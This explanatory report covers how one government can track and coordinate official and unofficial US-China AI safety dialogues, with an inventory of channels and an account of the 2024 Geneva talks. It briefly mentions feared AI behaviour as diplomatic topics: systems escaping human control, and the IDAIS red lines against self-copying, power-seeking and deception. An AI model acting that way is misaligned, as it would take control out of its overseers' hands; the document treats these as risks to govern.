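# Coordinating official and unofficial AI safety dialogues within one government

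## What official and unofficial AI dialogues are, and why one government has many

An AI safety dialogue is a meeting, usually one in a series, at which people from two or more countries discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence and what their governments might do about them. Some participants are serving officials with instructions. Others are professors, retired generals, former diplomats and think-tank staff who speak only for themselves. Unofficial dialogues between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, began in 2019. Official ones began in 2024, but a gap of more than two years followed the first meeting. Coordinating these dialogues is an internal task for one government, which has to keep track of which conversations are going on, tell the participants what officials would like to learn, and get the answers to the officials who need them.

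### The three tracks

Diplomats sort such meetings by "track", based on who attends and on whose authority. The terminology is about forty years old, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that runs several dialogues.

A Track 1 dialogue consists of official talks between people with authority to speak for their governments. Only this kind of dialogue can produce a commitment, such as a treaty, a joint statement or an agreed hotline. The United States and China held their first one on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included Commerce Department officials. The Chinese side consisted of officials from five ministries and agencies and from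 the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Official talks don't always produce a commitment. After Geneva, each government issued its own readout (a written summary of the meeting), and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article of May 2026, records no joint statement or common project. Six months later, however, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

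A Track 2 dialogue is an unofficial one between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. Joseph Montville, whose definition a Princeton University report adopts, described such contact as a way to help official leaders by exploring possible solutions without the demands of formal negotiation. The convener is the organisation that sets up the dialogue and chooses the participants. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing convene a long-running dialogue on AI in national security. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that their teams meet in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. At the ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams worked through the first six entries of a glossary,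 including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared definitions that their own governments' agencies had already published, rather than trying to agree on shared ones, so that each team could see what the other side meant by a word. The teams also report some shared understandings, e.g. that AI-enabled weapons should stay under appropriate human oversight, but these do not bind either government.

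A Track 1.5 dialogue falls between the two. It is unofficial, but some serving officials attend, usually in a private capacity, which lets them listen and argue without binding their ministries. On 25 August 2026 the Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party held the third round of their China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue. About forty people came to Beijing, and cooperation on AI was one of several topics, according to *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026), a report in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. Participants in such a meeting can exchange views, and some can take what they hear straight back to their offices. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University, told Feng that participants pass assessments and workable proposals to decision-making departments.

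The Beijing meeting also shows that the label "Track 1.5" does not establish who was in the room or for whom each person was speaking. An American official reading a report of such a meeting would need to know both. Feng writes of officials from both countries, but the only officials the article describes are Chinese; the Americans come from "strategic and business circles". The head of the party's International Department addressed the meeting and set out pathways for relations between the two countries, which someone attending in a private capacity would be unlikely to do.

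### Why governments want unofficial talks

Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, took part in several Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sacks said these discussions were valuable because people speak more freely about sensitive matters when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public. Sacks heard a shared sense of vulnerability in the unofficial meetings, but by September Washington was accusing Chinese companies of copying American models and threatening sanctions, and Beijing was accusing Washington of Cold War tactics.

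Unofficial participants also have time that officials lack. R. David Edelman, a former official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a United Nations conference, he said that people in government cannot sit through hundred-hour dialogues or write fifty-page studies of every part of a problem, and rely on outside experts to work out the possible directions. The glossary, for example, is slow, dull work that should be finished before negotiators argue over a text, and few senior officials could work on it for a week.

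Edelman's other argument concerns deniability, a government's ability to say that an idea raised unofficially was not its own. If an official proposes a limit on some use of AI in a Track 1 meeting, the other side may treat it as an offer, and may refuse it in public or quote it back years later. A retired general can suggest the same limit at a Track 2 meeting, and both governments can see how it is received before they adopt it, adopt part of it or drop it. The more closely a government scripts what its unofficial participants say, the less anyone will believe its denial, which limits how closely it can coordinate them.

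Unofficial talks can also continue after official ones stop. China cut off talks between the Chinese and US militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told KPBS that the Biden administration used unofficial (Track 2) dialogues to float ideas about the level at which military talks might resume and what they might cover. It then took the results into formal negotiations, and in November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military dialogue. Beran's account is unusually good evidence because she worked in the government and could say what officials did with what they learned.

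Other claims for Track 2 are harder to check, and most people who testify to the value of unofficial talks also attend or run them. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who takes part in unofficial talks on military AI, said that the leaders' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". The timing fits, since the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached the same position by the spring of 2024, some months before Biden and Xi did. But official diplomacy was pushing in the same direction. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a study for Sandia National Laboratories, reports that the United States had made the commitment in 2022, jointly with France and the United Kingdom, and had publicly urged China to follow. The unofficial talks probably helped,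 but no one outside the two governments can know whether the statement depended on them.

All of them accept that participants cannot commit anyone. "We are not the government," Edelman said. Track 1.5 and Track 2 agreements are not binding on states or enforceable, so Camp and Bachman would use such meetings to prepare or supplement official talks, or as a stopgap if those talks stop. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economics dialogue for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told KPBS that these dialogues can gain time and lay groundwork but need some support from both governments to work. Some participants complained in the same report that the Trump administration engages with them less than earlier administrations did.

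### Why AI has so many channels

By the spring of 2024, the research group Concordia AI had counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between the United States and China since 2022, a figure that Camp and Bachman repeat. Only two of the eight dealt specifically with the safety and governance of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

AI comes up in almost every part of a government's work. Ahead of the Beijing summit of May 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that China and the United States were considering three risks for their official agenda: frontier models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that do not behave as intended, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using freely available models. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) presents this as a narrowed list. Even so, the first item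 needs people who test models, the second belongs to a defence ministry, and the third needs specialists in cyber security and, where the fear is an engineered pathogen, in biosecurity. Outside the list, trade officials handle export controls on AI chips, while standards bodies and diplomats deal with technical standards and the role of the United Nations.

Beijing faces the same difficulty. As the two governments prepared for their 2026 talks, a source told Reuters that China would need about a month of internal consultation to decide which ministries should send people, according to Quartz (2026).

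Official delegations on AI also lack much of the knowledge they need, which is a standing reason to bring outsiders into the conversation. Governments own nuclear weapons and employ the people who understand them, but AI, as Edelman pointed out, is largely an invention of private companies with help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it. Unofficial dialogues have not fully solved this problem. Camp and Bachman found that most of them draw on people from foreign policy and the military and have too few from industry or the technical fields. They recommend adding dialogues that include scientists and engineers, which would further increase the number of dialogues.

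On the American side a newcomer needs to recognise five bodies and one testing centre.

- The National Security Council (NSC), in the White House, advises the president and brings the departments to a common position on foreign and defence policy.
- The State Department conducts diplomacy, and shared the lead with the NSC at Geneva.
- The Treasury is the finance ministry, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.
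- The Commerce Department administers export controls, including those on AI chips.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the small division of Commerce that assesses the safety of AI models.
- The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys and uses military AI and has its own line to the Chinese armed forces.

That last line is a separate Track 1 channel. American and Chinese defence officials held the nineteenth round of their policy coordination talks in Washington in December 2025, according to VietnamPlus' *Mỹ-Trung quyết định khôi phục kênh liên lạc quốc phòng*. The published account does not mention AI, but a question about autonomous weapons could come up there as easily as in a Treasury-led dialogue.

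Several of these names have changed, which can mislead anyone searching the records. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. An "SI dialogue" with China is therefore an AI dialogue. By November CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the Pentagon's AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office.

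Departments also work in one another's areas. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on AI chip exports, which Mint reported the Treasury and the NSC had directed and written. CAISI, which has a budget of $10 million a year, is part of Commerce, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). In October the president added a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The director of national intelligence leads it, and Vice President Vance and Bessent are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). A think tank with something to report from Beijing could reasonably send it to any of half a dozen offices.

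### The dates

- 2019: Brookings and Tsinghua begin their unofficial dialogue on AI in national security.
- November 2023: Biden and Xi agree to official talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024: the first official meeting takes place in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- January 2025: the American administration changes, and the planned second round of official talks lapses.
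- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a new official dialogue.
- September 2026: the two governments discuss AI in New York, and their leaders agree in Washington on a channel for reporting serious incidents.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet again in Shenzhen.

Chinese and American sources used the word "first" differently when describing the September AI talks. China's Commerce Ministry meant the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) makes clear. In American reports, such as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), it meant the first under President Trump. According to the American account in The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, the two sides had agreed in New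 York to set up a dialogue.

An American official may therefore discuss a question with a Chinese delegation without knowing that a group of retired officials explored it with Chinese experts a month earlier. The retired officials could not have committed the government to anything, but they may have learned which proposals would fail and why. Unless somebody in government has the job of asking them, the negotiator will find out what they learned only by chance.

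## Listing the dialogues that exist

The first task in coordinating dialogues is to list them, with one entry for each series of meetings, official or unofficial. An official who wants to know what unofficial participants heard must first know that they met. Many conveners announce their meetings, so one person could draft the list from published sources. The conveners would have to supply anything those sources leave out.

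### What to record

A list that records each dialogue's convener, funder, participants on both sides, topics, dates, outputs and official contact will meet most later needs.

Recording each dialogue's convener shows whom to telephone and prevents double counting. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip in April 2026 in which three Americans from three organisations travelled together to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss AI. If each organisation reported the trip, a careless compiler would list three dialogues. The funder matters because money affects which subjects a series takes up and whether it continues next year. Foundations are also a quick way to find unlisted dialogues, since one foundation may pay for several.

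The entry needs to give participants' institutions as well as their names. An American official who hears of a new Chinese view on testing models will want to know whether the speaker works on testing or at a foreign policy institute. Usually the speaker will be from a foreign policy institute. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, share Camp and Bachman's complaint about the shortage of technical experts, and Sun works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, maps the Chinese bureaucracy and suggests which organisations are best placed to discuss which aspects of AI, but warns that its internal politics are very hard to read from outside.

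"AI safety" is too vague to list as a dialogue's topic. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and participants in a 2025 dialogue noted that it does not match American usage (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy*, 2025). Two meetings on "AI safety" may therefore have had little in common. A precise entry, such as "methods for testing whether a model helps with pathogens", also alerts officials to a sensitive meeting in time to advise the participants. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that talks about advanced AI might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or accidentally disclose capabilities.

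The date of the next meeting is more useful than the date of the last one, because officials who want participants to raise a question must tell them before they leave. A series that has stopped should stay on the list, marked as dormant, since its participants still know what they learned.

Each entry should state what the dialogue produced, which can range from a signed text to nothing in writing. After the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. If the entry omits this, a negotiator could waste days looking for a text.

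The official contact is the named person in government who speaks to the convener. If that field is blank, probably nobody in government is asking the participants anything. Naming a contact is the quickest improvement an inventory makes possible.

### A sample inventory for late 2026

The oldest unofficial series on the list is between Brookings and Tsinghua, which Brookings (2025) dates to October 2019. It aims to find out how each side decides on the use of AI in national security and whether the two could agree on limits. The American R. David Edelman and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua appeared together at a United Nations conference in Geneva in mid-2026. Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China centre, said on Brookings' podcast that progress over the seven years had been "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden advances. One unproductive round is therefore not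 enough reason for an official to remove a series from the list.

A separate series of dialogues on military AI included a meeting in Thailand in 2024. An article in China-US Focus, an online journal, reports that participants in past expert exchanges on military AI clarified terms, worked through case studies and ran simulations, which its author found especially valuable.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that has run exchanges with China since 1972, convenes a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The eighth round, in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025, covered semiconductors, AI and mobile networks. The talks were off the record, but the two delegations published an agreed text with recommendations and a list of delegates, which provides the information for most of the fields in this entry.

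Scientists rather than diplomats lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The conveners include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, and the group issues public statements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reports that the group set out five "red lines" for AI systems in Beijing in March 2024: copying themselves without permission, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. In Venice that September, the group called for common safety frameworks and global funding of research, and it met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

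The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) runs an economics dialogue that includes AI. Scott Kennedy told KPBS that in such talks each side learns the other's red lines and how the other makes decisions.

In April 2026, Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, travelled with Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network and Karson Elmgren of IAPS to make the American case on loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too capable for people to oversee and correct. They spoke at two Chinese conferences and held side meetings with researchers, company representatives and officials. They planned to continue at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July.

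The Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue began in 2023 and includes Chinese local governments as well as central agencies and think tanks, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The NTI launched a forum on AI and biology in April 2024.

The official channels belong on the same list, because the purpose of the inventory is to connect the two kinds.

| Channel | Purpose | Latest known meeting | Known output |
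|---|---|---|---|
| **Unofficial** | | | |
| Brookings and Tsinghua (Track 2, since 2019) | AI in national security | Joint public appearance, Geneva, mid-2026; ninth closed round, Munich, February 2024 | Glossary of terms; shared understandings on human control |
| Military AI series (Track 2) | Military uses of AI | Thailand, 2024 | To be confirmed |
| National Committee and China-U.S. Green Fund (Track 2) | Digital economy, including chips and AI | Eighth round, Beijing, October 2025 | Agreed text with recommendations |
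| IDAIS (Track 2, since 2023) | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Shanghai, July 2025 | Public statements |
| CSIS (Track 2) | Economics, including AI | Under way in 2026; date to be confirmed | To be confirmed |
| Institute for Security and Technology and partners (visits) | Loss of control | Shanghai and Beijing, April 2026; return planned for July | Published account |
| Asia Society and the Communist Party's International Department (Track 1.5, since 2023) | Political trust, trade, AI | Third round, Beijing, August 2026 | Proposals from earlier rounds |
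| NTI AI-Bio Forum (Track 2) | Biological risks from AI | Launched April 2024; later dates to be confirmed | To be confirmed |
| **Official** | | | |
| AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultations | Shared AI risks | New York, September 2026 | Agreement to set up a continuing dialogue |
| Direct channel for serious AI incidents | Warning the other side | Leaders agreed to it in September 2026 | Whether it is working: to be confirmed |
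| Leaders' meetings | All subjects | Shenzhen, November 2026 | Understanding on military AI, reported orally by Bessent |
| Defence policy coordination talks | Military relations | Nineteenth round, Washington, December 2025 | No mention of AI in the published account |
| Geneva AI talks (dormant) | AI risks and governance | May 2024 | Separate readouts |

Each entry marked "to be confirmed" needs checking with a convener or a department, and other entries may already be out of date. The National Committee's digital economy dialogue met in October in both 2024 and 2025, so a ninth round was due in the autumn of 2026. In September the committee's incoming president, Sarah Beran, told KPBS that its next meeting would be within a couple of months, and that its planners wanted to build on whatever the two presidents said about AI. Beran did not name the dialogue, and the committee runs several,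 but a telephone call to the committee would settle whether she meant this one.

### Why the totals differ

The count of eight unofficial dialogues mentioned earlier comes from Beijing-based Concordia AI, which built a database and published a survey, *The State of China-Western Track 1.5 and 2 Dialogues on AI*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Concordia's chief executive, lists the survey among its references. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counts a dialogue if it was Track 1.5 or Track 2, focused on AI, took place in or after 2022, and involved China and Western countries. Some of the eight may not involve the United States, since a series between Chinese and European experts would also qualify.

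The latest known figure is twelve. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, attributed it to Concordia in a September 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describing the twelve as "Track IIs" between China and the West. He gave no list or criteria. The number may come from the new edition of Concordia's report, which was published in July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter. The higher figure does not necessarily mean that four new dialogues began between 2024 and 2026. Some of the original eight may have ended, the criteria may have changed, and it is unclear whether the twelve include Track 1.5 meetings, which the eight did.

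Small changes in the definition of a dialogue can change the count considerably. Concordia's report counted forty or more US-China dialogues on all subjects, and AI can come up in any of them. The sample inventory has eight unofficial entries, a total that matches Concordia's only by chance. If a dialogue must be mainly about AI, the National Committee, CSIS and Asia Society entries drop out and five remain. If it must also be a standing series rather than a visit, four remain. If it must instead have a dated event in the twelve months to December 2026, only three of the eight qualify, and one of those, the Geneva appearance, was a public panel.

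The broadest definition of an AI dialogue is the safest for coordination. A remark about export controls on AI chips is equally useful to the Treasury whether it comes from an economics dialogue or an AI dialogue. The inventory can include a column for how central AI is to each dialogue, so that readers can still count only those focused on AI.

### Which subjects are covered

Military AI, the economics of technology and loss of control over advanced systems each appear in two or more of the unofficial entries. This overlap is a problem when nobody compares what participants hear, but it can be useful. Retired generals and computer scientists will discuss loss of control differently, so a government learns something when both groups hear the same thing from different Chinese institutions.

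Far fewer dialogues cover biology. Concordia AI described the NTI forum and the organisation INHR's decision to add biology to its own AI dialogues, both from 2024, as the first China-Western discussions of how AI affects biological security. Yet biology ranked highly when Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for official dialogue by value and chance of progress. Seven were former officials with experience of US-China negotiations, and six were participants in unofficial AI talks. The four topics with the highest combined ratings were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The sample was tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts. Even so, the first three topics overlap heavily, and the NTI forum is the only dialogue in the inventory devoted to any of them.

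Cyber security comes up in several of the listed dialogues, but none is devoted to it. The former officials in Kimmel's poll gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks. The first was nuclear risk, and the second was using new AI models to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software, the freely shared code that both countries' systems depend on. No entry in the sample inventory names the second.

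None of the listed series has model testing or incident alerts as its main purpose, although the April visitors discussed ways to detect loss of control early. These two further gaps bear directly on the official talks. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech in which Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other to serious incidents. Unofficial experts could prepare both subjects, for instance by comparing test methods or working out what counts as "serious". Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* records that Xiao Qian proposed technical exchanges on evaluation and ways of communicating about incidents in May 2026. The National Committee's delegations had already recommended official talks on compatible testing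 methods, and a separate dialogue on loss of control among leading AI companies and safety experts.

An official who finds a gap in this list should ask around before paying for a new dialogue, because any list drawn from public sources will miss the most private meetings, which may also be the ones where people speak most freely. It can also be unclear whether a reported meeting belongs to a series already in the table. KPBS, for example, names no convener for the Track 2 discussions that Samm Sacks attended in the summer of 2026.

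### Voluntary registration or required reporting

A government can invite conveners to register their dialogues or require them to. Mandatory reporting would seem to produce a more complete list, but it needs a legal definition of a dialogue, which the examples above show would be hard to write. A narrow definition would miss the April trip, while a broad one would cover any professor who has dinner with a Chinese colleague at a conference. The requirement would also apply to only some of the organisers. IDAIS, for example, is led by Chinese, American and Canadian scientists and has met in Italy.

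Mandatory reporting would mainly harm the conversations themselves. Beran said that both sides need confidence that a dialogue is "a safe space to talk about issues". A Chinese scholar who knows that the American host must give the US government a list of names may stay home, or may come and recite official positions. Mandatory reporting would also weaken deniability, because participants who are legally required to report to their government look more like its agents.

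Voluntary registration will attract conveners who want official attention but may miss those who prefer discretion. According to Brookings, its team and Tsinghua's deliberately worked quietly, partly to help the US and Chinese governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. A government that relies on voluntary registration therefore has to look for quiet dialogues and ask their conveners about them.

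It is better to keep registration voluntary for most conveners and require reporting only where the government already has leverage over the people involved. The government can make registration a condition of its grants and instruct serving officials to report any Track 1.5 meeting they attend. The Chinese government does not need a register to learn about the Asia Society dialogue, because a department of the ruling party co-hosts it.

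Conveners have reason to register their dialogues if they get something in return. The National Committee's delegations asked for formal links between unofficial channels and the official talks of 2026. Kimmel urges governments to explain to outside experts which gaps in their knowledge need filling. A convener who registers could receive this explanation, the name of an official to call, and early notice when a planned meeting would clash with official talks.

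The government would have to accept limits in return. The form should cover only the seven facts, never who said what, and registration should give officials no veto over participants or topics. The list should stay inside government unless a convener agrees to publication. Many conveners would give up little by registering. Kelly and colleagues published their names, dates, subject and next planned stop about two weeks after leaving Beijing. For a series this open, an official can fill in most of the form from public sources and send it to the convener to correct.

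## How knowledge is lost when dialogues are not coordinated

An official can use a list of dialogues to find out whom to ask, but someone still has to ask and get the answer to the people who need it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying that Americans "get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its failures, by talking to Chinese officials. Unofficial talks offer the same kind of visibility, and a government can lose it in at least five ways.

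### Where findings go missing

Knowledge is lost most simply when nobody reports a finding to the government. A professor might come home from Shanghai, write a trip report for a foundation, and never hear from an official. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes the researchers in Track 2 dialogues and the people who brief Congress on AI as working in largely separate worlds. Even well-connected participants may depend on friendships to pass on what they learn. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former senior US official who belongs to the military AI series says that people with their background can go to old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". That works only while those colleagues are still in their jobs, and it leaves no written record. The failure to report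 a finding becomes visible when a negotiator is surprised by a position that Chinese experts have been explaining to unofficial visitors for months.

A participant may also report to the wrong department, or to only one of several that need the information. Before the military AI series met in Thailand in May 2024, its American members met Pentagon officials from policy and emerging technology offices, and they planned to meet them again afterwards. The Pentagon was the obvious audience for talks about testing weapons, but the group had also learned something about negotiating with Chinese counterparts. According to the former official, the Chinese preferred general principles until the Americans gave them invented cases to work through. In one case, a weapon kills another country's pilot because of a fault in its algorithm, and nobody believes it was an accident. The official called the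 exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who saw that they would have to discuss details. American diplomats could have used that technique when they met Chinese officials in Geneva at about the same time, but neither government listed a defence ministry among those present. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the diplomats about the technique.

Each extra person between the participant and the negotiator adds a chance that a report will be lost. Suppose a report has to pass through the convener, a State Department desk officer and a member of the NSC staff, and each of them passes on 80% of what they receive. If their decisions are independent, the chance that the report reaches the negotiator is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The 80% is invented, but three fairly conscientious people can still lose almost half of all reports without noticing.

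Conflicting messages from one government also make the other government's replies less informative. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, President Trump told Fox News that he wanted guardrails for AI, but that it was "a little hard" to put them on while the United States and China were competing. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would discuss guardrails and set up a protocol on best practices. Geopolitechs, which printed both interviews, added that the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue that Beijing had just confirmed. Chinese officials preparing for the talks had to guess which statement reflected American policy. A Chinese reply to one version reveals little about how Beijing would respond to the other. American officials can see the problem when a Chinese participant quotes one of them to another and asks which is right.

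When a government has many channels, the other side can also choose where to raise a request. If the Commerce Department refuses to ease controls on AI chips, Chinese officials can try diplomats who are eager for progress on safety, or a Chinese scholar can suggest to a retired American official that China cooperate on safety in return for eased controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls this exchange "chips for safety" and notes that it was rejected in 2024. Kimmel would keep export controls in the economic channels, where the two governments already discuss them. One sign that the other side is choosing among channels is the same request appearing in several of them within a few weeks, especially where the listeners have least reason to refuse it. An American who takes part in only one channel cannot see this pattern. The pattern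 does not prove a strategy, since Chinese officials may raise export controls everywhere simply because they resent them.

Finally, records and contacts disappear when people leave. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI, Collin Burns, four days into the job because Burns had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Anyone who had arranged to brief Burns would have had to start again with the successor, Chris Fall. A change of administration causes the same disruption in dozens of offices at once. One sign of this loss is that new officials have to rely on newspaper interviews to learn what their predecessors discussed. Much of what outsiders know about the Geneva meeting comes from such interviews, and the accounts conflict.

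### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed on official AI talks at their summit in November 2023. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) mentions months of preparation by both sides before the leaders made that commitment. The agenda was still open when the delegations met in Geneva six months after the summit. Seth Center, who led the State Department's team, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that they had gone there "to try and frame an agenda".

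Before their Geneva talks with China, American officials told reporters that they expected an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI, with an emphasis on advanced systems and no particular deliverables, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They ruled out joint research and said that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". An official quoted in CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* expected a broader discussion of "the full range of risks", and Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported that the Americans would also complain about China's military and security uses of AI.

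A Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America and Oceania led China's delegation to the meeting, although the ministry's arms control department normally handles negotiations on global AI governance. Geopolitechs concluded from this in May 2024 that China saw the meeting mainly as part of managing relations with the United States, similar to climate talks, and that AI safety came second.

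| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Tarun Chhabra (NSC) and Seth Center (State Department) | Yang Tao (Foreign Ministry, North American and Oceanian Affairs) |
| Others present | Commerce Department | Ministry of Science and Technology; National Development and Reform Commission (economic planning); Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; the party's foreign affairs office |
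| Main interest | Technical risks of advanced AI | Relations with Washington, including export controls |
| Complaint in its own readout | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| View of global governance | Build "global consensus" | The United Nations should lead |

Four people who attended the U.S.-China talks on AI told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans' high hopes were soon dashed. The newspaper's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The official readouts were more polite. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese Foreign Ministry, in Geopolitechs' translation, called it in-depth, professional and constructive. Each government recorded its own complaint and left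 out the other's, so an American official who read only the White House statement would not have learned that China had complained.

Later writers disagree about who attended the Geneva meeting. Singer describes American technical experts facing Chinese foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also call the meeting a mismatch. The Asia Society finds that technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva". These accounts may describe the same people. Chhabra and Center were policy officials who specialised in technology, but testing AI models was not their job, and neither government published the names of the rest of its team. "Foreign policy experts" may also be a poor description of a Chinese delegation that included the science and industry ministries. MacCarthy and Schonander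 also write that the meeting focused on military applications, but neither readout supports this. A new negotiator should be able to settle such questions from an internal record within an hour.

For some months the channel looked likely to continue. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing in August 2024. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the Chinese press release after the meeting pointed to a second round. The leaders' statement on nuclear weapons followed in November. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the work must have begun before Geneva. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team during the transition to continue the dialogue, and that they "didn't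 seem particularly interested". The administration's interest grew only in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

### What better preparation could have changed

On Brookings' podcast, Ryan Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Hass was outside government at the time, but the attendees' accounts and Center's remark about framing an agenda support his judgement. Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results, but considers it a step forward that the two sides identified areas of risk needing further work. He was responsible for the policy, so he has some reason to be generous. They could both be right, since a badly prepared first meeting can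 be better than none.

Some of the trouble at Geneva was avoidable. Geopolitechs gives a first-hand account of several discussions of AI governance, held in China and abroad in the months around the meeting, in which American and Chinese experts consistently had different concerns. The Americans wanted to know whether China took the catastrophic risks of advanced models seriously. Most of the Chinese were more concerned with China's right to develop AI and with how far American export controls would go. If an official had collected impressions like these beforehand, the American delegation would have known what to expect, and could have sent Beijing a draft agenda, asked for named technical specialists, and set aside a fixed period for the argument about chips.

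The Americans' statement that technology protection was not negotiable shows that they expected the subject to come up. But they seem not to have foreseen how little interest the Chinese side would have in anything else.

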